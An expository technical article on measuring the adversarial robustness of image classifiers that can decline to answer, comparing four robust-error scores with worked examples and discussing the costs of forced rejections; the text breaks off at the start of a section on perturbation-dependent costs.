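# Measuring the adversarial robustness of classifiers that can decline to answer

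## What a reject option changes when a classifier is attacked

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. A classifier with a reject option can also decline to answer, a response usually written as ⊥. Researchers were studying the idea by 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). A reject option suits work such as medical diagnosis, where a doctor can take over the cases the classifier rejects. More recently, researchers have tried it as a defence against attackers who alter inputs to cause mistakes. Measuring such a defence is harder than measuring an ordinary classifier, because a refusal is neither right nor wrong.

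### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a classifier err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the usual case with a picture of a panda. The attacker changes it so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the network no longer answers "panda". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's error and found that a barely perceptible one was enough to make it misclassify an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

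Part of the explanation is arithmetic, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed. A unit in a network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every value by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the sum, raises it by ε·m·n. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the total change grows with the number of pixels. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, an ε of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label of a picture. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a larger ε of 0.25 led one network to mislabel 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such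 high confidence on wrong answers is a problem for any defence that rejects inputs when the network's confidence is low.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the evaluator allows between a clean input x and the input x′ that the attacker submits. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with a picture of something else, and changing the label would not be a mistake. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption behind the limit, which is that small changes do not alter the true class.

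Two common distances are the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞) and the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 for the largest change and 0.5 for the Euclidean distance, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. An attacker with the Euclidean budget can instead concentrate the whole change on a handful of pixels, altering them by more than 8/255. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with both the distance and the budget.

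Neither distance perfectly measures whether two images look the same. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small experiment in which people labelled CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They scored around 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original label. Real attackers may also ignore limits on distance. Someone who writes malware can change as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues accept that bounded attacks are a narrow test, but a classifier that fails this test will almost certainly fail a realistic one too.

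Ordinary test error is a classifier's average error on unmodified inputs. Error under attack is the share of test inputs for which at least one allowed perturbation makes the classifier fail. Evaluators can't try every perturbation of an image, so they run the strongest attacks they have. The error they measure is a lower bound on the true error under attack, because a better attack may find failures that theirs missed.

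The usual baseline is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly searches for damaging perturbations of the training images and trains the network to label the altered images correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack.

Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10, the best of 98 models correctly labels 75.28% of images under attack, and the mean is 53.44%. The best model comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which raised the record from 73.71% by filtering small variations out of the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. The same technique reached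 87.28% under the Euclidean budget. Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. The record model labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier without such training. Rejection is attractive because even the best model still mislabels about a quarter of images under attack, and a classifier might at least be able to decline to label them.

### How to build a reject option

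The simplest design adds a certainty score and a threshold to an existing classifier. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines this as returning the classifier's answer if the score M(x) is at least the threshold t, and "don't know" otherwise. The most common score is the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own top label. This score requires no extra computation, and the operator can make the classifier more or less cautious by changing t.

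Another design puts a separate detector, often a second network, in front of the classifier to decide whether to let each input through. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the detector works with any classifier and that developers can add it to a system already in use. But the detector does not receive the classifier's answer, so it cannot easily learn where the classifier tends to err. Training the two together can reduce this problem. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a rejection function alongside the classifier on perturbed inputs, and rejects an input whenever the function's value is zero or less. Such a function can reject inputs that a confidence threshold would have to accept.

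A developer can also build rejection into the classifier as an extra class, so that a ten-class network has eleven outputs and the last means "adversarial" or "no answer". The network then learns to label and to refuse at the same time, and each can improve the other. This design is less flexible, because changing how often the network refuses may require retraining it.

The design of the reject option hardly matters for scoring. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) treats every detector as a single function that returns either a label or ⊥ (rejection), and an evaluator can do the same. The design matters more to the attacker because it determines what he has to fool.

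### Four results instead of two

Without a reject option an input has two possible results, right and wrong. With one there are four, which Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, obtain by crossing two questions: would the label be right, and does the rule accept the input? Take an invented classifier that labels 920 of 1,000 clean inputs correctly, and give it a rule that rejects 90 of them:

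| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 880 | 40 |
| Label wrong | 30 | 50 |

Without the rejection rule, the classifier was right on 92% of inputs and wrong on 8%. With the rule, it is right on 88%, wrong on 3%, and declines to answer the remaining 9%. A reader who sees "88% accuracy" and infers a 12% error rate counts the rejections as mistakes.

Dividing by only the 910 accepted inputs makes the percentages add up to 100% again, with 96.7% right and 3.3% wrong. But the rule itself selected those inputs. Condessa and colleagues point out that two rules can both score 100% on accepted inputs even though one of them has also rejected many right answers. A classifier could even get a perfect score by answering only its easiest input. Reports of accuracy on accepted inputs should therefore include coverage, the share of inputs that get a label, which is 91% here.

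The clean rejection rate also has more than one valid denominator. It is 9% of all clean inputs, but 4.3% (40 of 920) of those the classifier would have labelled correctly. With the reject rule, the classifier gives 40 fewer right answers and 50 fewer wrong ones, so whether the rule helps depends on how much a refusal is worth compared with a right or wrong answer.

An attack complicates the table further because each test input now stands for all its perturbed versions within the budget. The classifier may label one version correctly, reject a second and mislabel a third, so the input belongs in several cells until the evaluator decides which version counts. An attacker may be able to turn the same input into either an accepted error or a rejection, so the shares of inputs vulnerable to each can add up to more than 100%.

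### Tampered inputs and wrong answers

Developers of reject options have pursued two aims that are easy to confuse. Some want to detect tampering, so the classifier should reject a perturbed input whatever label it would have received. Others want to prevent mistakes, so the classifier should reject any input it would mislabel, whether the cause is an attacker, a blurred photograph or a hard case. The older literature has a similar division. Hendrickx and colleagues separate novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for inputs on which the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart. They place adversarial examples under novelty.

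For an ordinary network, rejecting perturbed inputs is nearly the same as rejecting mislabelled ones, because almost every perturbed input is mislabelled. Pang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step gradient attack. An ordinary network labelled 0.22% of the perturbed images correctly, and an adversarially trained one labelled 53.58% correctly. They conclude that a rejection rule for adversarially trained models should reject inputs that would be mislabelled, rather than all inputs that have been perturbed. The case for this is stronger now that the record accuracy on perturbed images is 75.28%. At that accuracy, a perfect detector of perturbed images would reject about three correct labels for every wrong one.

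This argument is good when the system's purpose is to deliver correct labels. But an operator who mainly wants to know that an attack is under way can still use a rejection as an alarm. Rejection may also be the most sensible response to an altered image that no longer fits its original label. An evaluation that still uses that label will penalise the classifier for reading the image as a person would.

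Mistakes are hard to catch even when an attack makes no attempt to get past the rejection rule. Pang and colleagues set a confidence threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly labelled inputs and measured accuracy on the inputs that remained. On clean images, the threshold raised accuracy from 95.36% to 98.40% for the ordinary network and from 82.67% to 87.39% for the adversarially trained one. It helped much less under an attack that aimed only to change the predicted label. The adversarially trained network rose from 53.58% to 57.23%, while the ordinary one fell from 0.22% to 0.18% because its wrong answers were as confident as its right ones. For comparison, they tried an ideal score, the probability that the network assigns to the true label, which nobody knows when the system is in use. With that score, the adversarially trained network reached 88.75% on perturbed images, so confidence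 alone missed most of the improvement that rejection could provide.

### What the attacker wants

When a classifier must answer, the attacker wants it to give either any wrong label or a particular one. In the malware example of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker needs a malicious program to be labeled harmless and may have no interest in the opposite mistake. A reject option makes the attack harder because the attacker now needs an accepted error, meaning that the altered input gets the wrong label and also gets past the rejection rule. Kato and colleagues note that an attacker who targets only the classifier is weaker than one who targets both the classifier and the rejection rule, so a test has to specify how much the attacker knows about the rule.

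An attacker may instead want the classifier to decline to answer. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving system that declines to classify a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to react properly, and a person may have to adjust the speed. An attacker who wants to disrupt the service has then succeeded without causing a wrong label. This will often be easier than causing one, since the attacker only has to make the classifier uncertain, not push it to another answer. In a malware scanner, by contrast, declining to answer may send the file to quarantine, which the malware's author wants to avoid.

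Most studies of rejection under attack have counted only errors on inputs the classifier accepts. Chen and colleagues criticize these studies for letting the classifier reject perturbed inputs without penalty. Rejecting a clean input usually is penalized. Tramèr, for instance, counts it as an error so that a system that rejects everything doesn't appear perfectly robust.

Before running any attack, an evaluator therefore has to set the distance and the budget, as for any classifier. The evaluator also has to decide whether a refusal counts as a gain for the attacker and, if so, how heavily to penalize the defender for it. A third decision is the maximum share of clean inputs that the threshold may reject, with the denominator stated. The attack has to be strong enough to test the rejection rule as well as the labels. These choices can change the reported robust error more than the choice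 of defence does. Suppose an attacker can turn 10 of 100 test inputs into accepted errors and can get another 30 rejected but not mislabelled. The robust error is 10% if refusals carry no penalty and 40% if they count as failures.

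## Deciding whether a rejected perturbed input is a success or a failure

Researchers disagree about how to score a perturbed input that the classifier rejects. At least four scores are in use, and their names are easy to mix up.

### Four definitions

All four use the same notation. The classifier f returns a label or ⊥. The test set holds N clean inputs, and each input x has a true label y. The attacker may replace x with any version x′ inside the perturbation budget, including x itself. The expression 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Its maximum over all allowed x′ is 1 if any x′ makes the statement true, so each sum below counts test inputs, not perturbed images.

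Standard robust error treats ⊥ like any other wrong answer:

standard robust error = (1/N) · Σ max 1{f(x′) ≠ y}

An input passes only if the classifier labels every allowed version of it correctly, so refusing any version counts as a failure. Evaluators score ordinary classifiers the same way. Adding a reject option can never improve this score, because a guess in place of a refusal might be right, and a wrong guess counts no worse than a refusal.

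Researchers apply this score in two ways. Chen and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, as we do here. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, ignore the threshold and measure the error of the same network with its reject option switched off. Their score is never higher than Chen and colleagues'.

Robust error with detection comes from Tramèr. The classifier may reject altered versions, but it has to label the clean input correctly:

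robust error with detection = (1/N) · Σ max 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}}

Refusing a clean input counts as a failure, but a perturbed input causes a failure only when the classifier accepts it and gives it a wrong label. Papers often report robust accuracy with detection, which is 100% minus the resulting error rate.

The accepted-error rate under attack drops the condition on the clean input:

accepted-error rate = (1/N) · Σ max 1{f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}}

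In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) used this score for a system with one detector per class. The classifier picks a label, the detector for that class scores the image, and the system rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. They argue that rejecting a perturbed image is always correct, even if the classifier labeled it correctly. Their formula uses only one version of each test image, the perturbed one their attack produced. An evaluator who uses this formula should also check the clean image, because an attack can accidentally make the system reject an image it would otherwise have accepted and mislabeled, which lowers the measured error.

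Conditional robust error, which Stutz and colleagues call confidence-thresholded robust test error, divides the same accepted errors by a smaller number:

conditional robust error = Σ max 1{f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ÷ Σ max 1{f(x′) ≠ ⊥}

The denominator counts the inputs that have at least one version the classifier accepts, whatever label it gives. When the threshold is zero, the classifier accepts everything and the formula becomes standard robust error. Stutz and colleagues wanted this property so that they could compare their results with those of classifiers that always answer.

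### One classifier, four results

Take an invented classifier and 1,000 test inputs. Without an attack, it accepts and correctly labels 900, accepts and mislabels 40, and rejects 60. Suppose also that the evaluator knows exactly what an attacker can do to each input:

| Clean input | What the attacker can achieve | Inputs | Standard robust error | Robust error with detection | Accepted-error rate |
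|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right | Nothing | 400 | pass | pass | pass |
| Accepted, right | A refusal, but no accepted error | 300 | fail | pass | pass |
| Accepted, right | An accepted error | 200 | fail | fail | fail |
| Accepted, wrong | Already an accepted error | 40 | fail | fail | fail |
| Rejected | An accepted error | 35 | fail | fail | fail |
| Rejected | Acceptance, but only with the right label | 15 | fail | fail | pass |
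| Rejected | Nothing, since every version meets a refusal | 10 | fail | fail | pass |

Adding up the failures gives a standard robust error of 60.0%, a robust error with detection of 30.0% and an accepted-error rate of 27.5%. The conditional robust error leaves the last 10 inputs out of the denominator because the classifier never accepts any version of them. The numerator is still the 275 accepted errors, so the rate is 275/990, or 27.8%.

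The 30-point gap between the first two scores comes entirely from the 300 inputs on which the attacker can force a refusal but not an accepted error. The next gap, 2.5 points, comes from the 25 inputs that the classifier rejects when clean and that the attacker cannot turn into accepted errors.

Of the 60 clean inputs that the classifier rejects, it would have labelled 30 correctly and 30 wrongly. All four scores treat a rejection that avoided a mistake the same as one that discarded a correct answer.

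If an evaluator ignores the threshold, as Stutz and colleagues do for the standard score, the result can't be calculated from the table alone. It depends on which labels the classifier predicted for the inputs it rejected, and could be anywhere from 27.5% to 60.0%.

For a fixed classifier and threshold, the four scores always fall in this order, with standard robust error highest and the accepted-error rate lowest. Only the step between robust error with detection and conditional robust error is not obvious. Suppose that, of *N* inputs, the attacker can turn *a* into accepted errors, and the classifier rejects every version of another *d*. The conditional score is *a*/(*N* − *d*), and robust error with detection is at least (*a* + *d*)/*N*. Adding *d* to the top and bottom of the first fraction gives the second, and this never lowers a fraction between 0 and 1.

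The three scores that let a classifier reject perturbed inputs without penalty differ from one another by at most the fraction of all clean inputs it rejects. If it rejects 1% of clean inputs, choosing among these scores changes the result by at most one percentage point, but switching from any of them to standard robust error can change it by dozens of points.

In practice, evaluators replace each maximum with the largest value their attacks find, which slightly complicates the conditional score. Stutz and colleagues use two versions of each input, the clean one and the most damaging altered one. They count an error if the classifier accepts and mislabels either version, and they keep the input in the denominator if it accepts either. Their attack is designed to find confident wrong answers, so it usually misses versions that the classifier accepts and labels correctly. In the example, the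 15 inputs accepted only in such versions would leave the denominator, and the score would rise to 275/975, or 28.2%. With a perfect attack, the computed figure is therefore an upper bound. A weak attack misses accepted errors, which lowers the figure.

The 35 inputs that the classifier rejects when clean but accepts under attack also need care. An attacker who wants an accepted error has good reason to raise the certainty score of an input that the classifier would otherwise reject. Stutz and colleagues count these inputs in both the numerator and the denominator of their fraction, even if the network would have mislabelled the clean version too.

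### Lowering a score by rejecting more

The simplest test of a score is a classifier that rejects everything, which is useless even though it never gives a wrong answer. The table below shows results for this classifier and for three less extreme changes to the example classifier. The first change makes the example classifier reject all versions of 200 of the 400 inputs that were safe from attack. The second makes it reject all versions of the 200 inputs that it labels correctly when clean but that an attacker can turn into accepted errors. The third makes it reject every altered input but leaves its answers on clean inputs unchanged.

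| Score | Original | Refuses 200 safe inputs | Refuses 200 vulnerable inputs | Refuses every altered input | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust error | 60.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust error with detection | 30.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Accepted-error rate | 27.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Conditional robust error | 27.8% | 34.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | undefined |

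The accepted-error rate gives the useless classifier a perfect 0%. The conditional score becomes 0/0, so the evaluator can at least see that something is wrong. But a classifier that accepts only one easy input and labels every version of it correctly scores 0/1, which is also perfect. The clean-input condition in Tramèr's definition prevents this by counting every refused clean input as a failure.

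Refusing the vulnerable inputs is a less obvious way to get a good figure. It cuts the accepted-error rate from 27.5% to 7.5%, but the classifier now answers only 700 clean inputs correctly instead of 900. Only some operators would welcome that exchange, and they cannot detect it from the accepted-error rate alone. Robust error with detection stays at 30.0% because each of these inputs still counts as a failure, as an accepted error before the change and as a clean refusal after it.

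Refusing safe inputs does not change the accepted-error rate but raises the other three. The conditional score rises because the errors stay the same while the denominator shrinks, so it partly guards against pointless refusals, but not against refusals that remove errors. Stutz and colleagues deal with this by first fixing the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of the clean images that the network labels correctly.

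Robust error with detection also has a weakness, shown in the fourth column of figures. A classifier that answers only on unperturbed inputs scores 10.0%, although an attacker can make it reject any input by making the slightest change. Only standard robust error reveals the problem, by rising to 100%.

Guessing on doubtful inputs instead of passing them to a person never raises standard robust error and often lowers it. This gives developers a reason to remove the reject option.

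### Real models under more than one score

The results of Stutz and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, trains a network to be confident on clean images and to spread its confidence more evenly over all the classes as a perturbation grows. A threshold then rejects the low-confidence images. The training does little to make the network label strongly perturbed images correctly.

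They compared it with ordinary adversarial training on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, letting the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.03. With the threshold in place, the conditional robust error was 38.5% for their method and 54.9% for adversarial training. Without the threshold, the errors were 91.0% and 56.9%, so adversarial training did better. If refusals counted as failures, their method's error would be at least 91.0%, because refusing an input could never lower it. Both rankings are correct, the first for a service in which a refusal is acceptable and the second for one in which the user needs a label every time.

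Chen and colleagues found an even wider gap when they tested the same method on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. The classifier rejected 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%, so its robust error with detection was 24.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, they found a perturbation of 0.02 or less that made the classifier reject the input. Those perturbations are well within the budget, so the classifier's standard robust error is at least 99.30%.

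Stutz and colleagues reported a conditional robust error of 11.9% for their method on MNIST at this budget. The change of score can account for at most 1.82 points of the increase to 24.50%, because the two scores can't differ by more than the share of clean images rejected, which was 1.82%. The rest must come from differences in the attacks, the thresholds or the trained networks.

### Whether a refusal should count as a success

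One argument for counting a rejection as a success is that it can stop attackers from getting what they want. A malware author, for example, gains nothing from a refusal that sends the file to quarantine, and counting that refusal as a failure would treat it as equivalent to letting the malware through. Evaluators who want to know whether rejection helps also have to give it some credit, because under standard robust error a refusal is never better than a guess.

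But a refusal can itself do harm, as in the speed limit example. Chen and colleagues also worry that if the score does not penalize refusing perturbed inputs, developers may train classifiers that refuse many slightly altered inputs they could have labelled correctly. The usual figures would not show this.

Robust error with detection also makes a somewhat arbitrary distinction. It counts refusing a clean image as a complete failure but does not penalize refusing the same image with one pixel slightly brighter. A deployed classifier cannot determine which of the two it has received, and the user needs an answer equally in both cases.

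This last objection is weaker for ordinary use. Clean test images already contain the usual variation in lighting, focus and noise, so the clean rejection rate includes the refusals this variation causes. The 99.30% figure is for the worst small perturbation that Chen and colleagues could find for each image, and random noise of the same size might cause few refusals. The objection is strongest when someone is deliberately trying to cause refusals.

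Whether to count a rejection as a success or a failure depends mostly on whether an attacker would benefit from it and whether the operator has a workable fallback. If rejections stop the service and nobody can step in, standard robust error is the right score. A car that has to act on a sign within a second or two is close to this case.

Robust error with detection suits systems that must work normally for honest users but can safely reject suspicious inputs, such as a bank system that sends doubtful cheques to a clerk. It is also the best of the three free-rejection scores to report as the main result, because a developer cannot improve it by rejecting clean inputs. Tramèr encourages reporting it in detection papers, partly because it can be compared directly with results for ordinary classifiers.

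The accepted-error rate suits an operator who cares only about how often a wrong answer gets through and who tracks the effects of refusals separately. It should never be reported alone. Yin and colleagues pair it with clean accuracy, the share of all clean inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. The example classifier has a clean accuracy of 90.0% and an accepted-error rate of 27.5%. These add up to more than 100% because 200 inputs count toward both figures, since the system labels them correctly when they are clean but accepts and mislabels them under attack. Subtracting clean accuracy from 100% therefore does not give the accepted-error rate.

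Conditional robust error is most useful for comparing a classifier that can refuse with one that cannot, provided the clean rejection rate is low and reported. Readers can easily mistake it for the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. The denominator counts an input if the classifier accepts any version of it, including versions that the attacker would never submit. An attacker who submits only versions that the classifier accepts and misclassifies can make every accepted answer wrong, even when conditional robust error is low.

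If there is room for two numbers, the most informative pair is standard robust error and robust error with detection. The difference between them is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly when clean and on which an attacker can force a refusal but not an accepted error. An operator who knows the consequences of a refusal can then decide how much that share matters. Chen and colleagues define a range of scores between these two, which penalize refusing a small perturbation more heavily than refusing a large one.

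### Detector figures that match none of the four

Many papers report results for the detector instead of the whole system. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network to check the first one's answers, and reject an image if the second network gives too little support to the first one's label. They report a bypass rate, the share of successful attacks that the detector fails to catch. An attack counts as successful only if the first network labelled the clean image correctly and the attack then changed its label to the wrong one the attacker had chosen. On CIFAR-10, the bypass rate was 57.23% under an attack aimed at both networks, with 5.55% of clean images rejected.

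None of the four scores can be calculated from this figure alone, because they also depend on how often the attack fools the classifier. Suppose a classifier resists attack on 90% of inputs and its detector misses half of the attacks on the remaining 10%. The bypass rate is 50%, but only 5% of inputs become accepted errors. The first network in *Learning to Verify* had 92.98% clean accuracy and no adversarial training of its own. If the attack could fool it on every image that it labels correctly, and the bypass rate were the same across all those images, about 53% of test images would become accepted errors. Images that it mislabels without an attack would add to that.

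*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses measures that are less like the four scores. It tests a detector for models that take both images and text, using equal numbers of clean and perturbed images and a threshold chosen to reject about 2% of clean ones. It reports recall, the share of perturbed images that the detector flags; precision, the share of flagged images that are perturbed; and F1, which combines the two. These measures ignore whether the model would have answered correctly. Precision also depends on the share of images that are perturbed. A detector that flags half of the perturbed images and 2% of the clean ones has a precision of 96% on an equal mixture, but only about 20% if one image in 100 is perturbed.

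The phrase "false positive rate" is particularly confusing because it has two opposite meanings. Stutz and colleagues and Yin and colleagues treat clean images as the positives, so a false positive is a perturbed image that is accepted. For Tramèr and for Vashagh and Razavi-Far, it is a clean image that the detector rejects. A low rate is good under both definitions, but a reader who confuses them will mistake how often a detector rejects clean images for how often it fails under attack.

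Even papers that agree on the direction may count different inputs. Yin and colleagues define their false positive rate with the same formula as their accepted-error rate, so it includes images that the classifier would mislabel without any attack. Stutz and colleagues exclude those images from their false positive rate, which favors adversarial training over their own method on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training had a false positive rate of 47.6%, compared with 59.9% for their method, a lead of 12.3 points. Under conditional robust error, which includes mistakes on clean images, the lead shrinks to 5.7 points (62.7% compared with 68.4%) because adversarial training makes more of those mistakes.

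A reader can sometimes calculate an upper bound on robust error with detection from a detector's published rates. Tramèr adds the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, the share of attacks that it misses, and the underlying classifier's error on clean inputs. If the attacks were as strong as possible, the true error cannot exceed this sum. In the example, the detector rejects 6.0% of clean inputs. It misses 22.2% of attacks if the evaluator measures misses over the 900 inputs that are accepted and correctly classified when clean. The underlying classifier's error is 7.0%, because it mislabels 40 accepted inputs and would mislabel 30 of the rejected ones.

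The sum is 35.2%, compared with a true score of 30.0%. Three percentage points of the excess come from double-counting the 30 inputs that the classifier rejects and would also mislabel. The other 2.2 points come from dividing the misses by 900 instead of 1,000. The method needs two rates measured at the same threshold. Some papers report only the area under the detector's curve, which averages over all thresholds, and Tramèr could not derive a useful limit from that.

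## Scoring when rejection has a cost

Standard robust error counts a forced rejection the same as a wrong answer, while robust error with detection counts it as harmless. The actual harm usually lies somewhere between the two. An evaluator can account for it by assigning every rejection the same penalty or by using a penalty that shrinks as the perturbation gets larger.

### What happens after a rejection

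A system needs a fallback for the inputs its classifier rejects. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe the drawbacks of different fallbacks. A simpler model or a fixed rule usually gives worse answers, so average answer quality falls linearly as the rejection rate rises. A human reviewer can keep the quality up, but Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model. Because the model runs first on every input, the average time per input is the model's time plus *a* times the reviewer's time, where *a* is the share of inputs rejected. Sending 1% of inputs to a person therefore makes the average time 11 times that of the model alone, and sending half makes it 501 times.

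Some systems stop when they decline to answer, and a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 illustrates the harm this can do. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests delayed the replies, which added to congestion. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Reply Comments* to the state regulator (2026) reports, using Waymo's figures, that 829 cars were in the area and stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. But one stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

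The episode shows that the cost of a rejection can depend on how many others arrive at the same time, although nobody was attacking the cars and asking for confirmation is not quite the same as a classifier returning ⊥. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to lie in how the company managed its operations, not in the cars' software. If a team of reviewers can clear 60 cases an hour, it can keep up when 50 arrive each hour. If 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 an hour, and after four hours a new case has to wait two hours.

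Most scores ignore this effect. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for it by studying a system that learns when to pass questions to experts who may already be busy. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that in automated office work, the share of cases a system hands over cannot show whether the system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases afterwards.

### Forcing rejections as an attack

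If rejections have serious consequences, an attacker can do damage just by causing them. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls this an underconfidence attack. The attacker searches within the perturbation budget for the change that makes the model most uncertain, so that operators stop relying on its answers.

Chen and colleagues show how to attack several kinds of reject option so that the classifier rejects the image. Against a confidence threshold, the attack changes the image step by step to lower the network's highest class probability, whichever class that is. Against a network with an extra "no answer" class, it raises the probability of that class. They run 200 steps from several starting points, with three step sizes, and count the attack as successful if any run ends in a rejection.

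The measured error depends heavily on the choice of attack. Chen and colleagues' defence makes small changes to each input and rejects the input if its label changes. They tested one version on MNIST with two attacks that force rejections. The first searched for images whose labels would differ before and after the defence's changes, and it gave a standard robust error of 34.2%. The second lowered the network's confidence both before and after those changes, and the error rose to 87.7%. An evaluator who used only the first attack would have missed most of the rejections that an attacker could force.

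Attackers can also make a system stop without using any mathematics. Fortune (2023) reported on a "Week of Cone", in which activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED described one car that switched on its flashing lights and sat still. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) looked for similar weaknesses in driving software, using harmless objects such as cardboard boxes left beside the road. A limit on changes to pixel values does not cover any of these attacks.

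An attacker may cause rejections for profit rather than disruption. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) study systems that pass some cases to experts. They point out that an attacker could steer cases towards a partner, such as a specialist doctor, who earns a fee for each one. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a language model's safety filter block legitimate users' requests.

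An attacker who can interfere with training can set up rejections in advance. Lorenz and colleagues attacked systems that use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small perturbation could change the network's label. If the proof fails, the system rejects the input. They trained a digit classifier so that the proof usually failed when a small white square appeared in the corner of the image. For perturbations of up to 0.04, the certifier approved 95.6% of ordinary images but only 10.5% of images with the square, so tests on ordinary images would not reveal the attack. If people reviewed every rejected image at 1,000 times the cost of running the model, images with the square would cost on average about 20 times as much to process as ordinary ones.

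### Charging the same for every rejection

The simplest scoring rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an accepted error, a constant c to a rejection and 0 to a correct label. It goes back to C. K. Chow's work on rejection in 1957 and 1970. If a classifier's label has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is 1 − p for answering and c for rejecting. The classifier should therefore reject whenever p is below 1 − c. For example, if c is 0.2, it should reject any input on which its confidence is below 80%, provided its confidence is accurate.

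Kato and colleagues apply this model to classifiers under attack. With two classes, they keep c between 0 and 1/2. At 1/2 or more there is no reason to reject, because a random guess is wrong only half the time, and at 0 the classifier can reject everything without penalty. They score each input by the most costly result that the attacker can achieve:

loss with constant cost = (1/N) · Σ max [1{f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} + c · 1{f(x′) = ⊥}]

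When c is less than 1, the attacker does best by causing an accepted error if possible and a rejection otherwise. In the 1,000-input example, the attacker can cause accepted errors on 275 inputs and only rejections on another 325. The loss is therefore (275 + 325c)/1000, which is 27.5% at c = 0 (the accepted-error rate under attack), 34.0% at c = 0.2, and 60.0% at c = 1 (the standard robust error).

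This formula helps an operator choose between classifiers. Suppose a second classifier always answers and has a robust error of 40%. The example classifier has the lower loss only if c is below about 0.38. The operator may find it hard to set c exactly but easy to judge whether it is above or below 0.38.

A low constant cost still rewards rejecting too much. A classifier that rejects everything has a loss of c. At c = 0.2 that is 20%, which is lower than the example classifier's 34.0% under attack. If attackers have altered every input, and having a person handle each one does a fifth of the harm of a mistake, the operator should switch the classifier off. But attackers rarely alter everything. On clean inputs the example classifier makes 40 accepted errors and 60 rejections, for a loss of only 5.2% at the same cost, so it is worth running as long as attackers alter fewer than about half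 of the inputs. An evaluator who uses a constant cost should report the loss on clean inputs next to the loss under attack, so that operators can make this calculation.

### Charging less for larger perturbations

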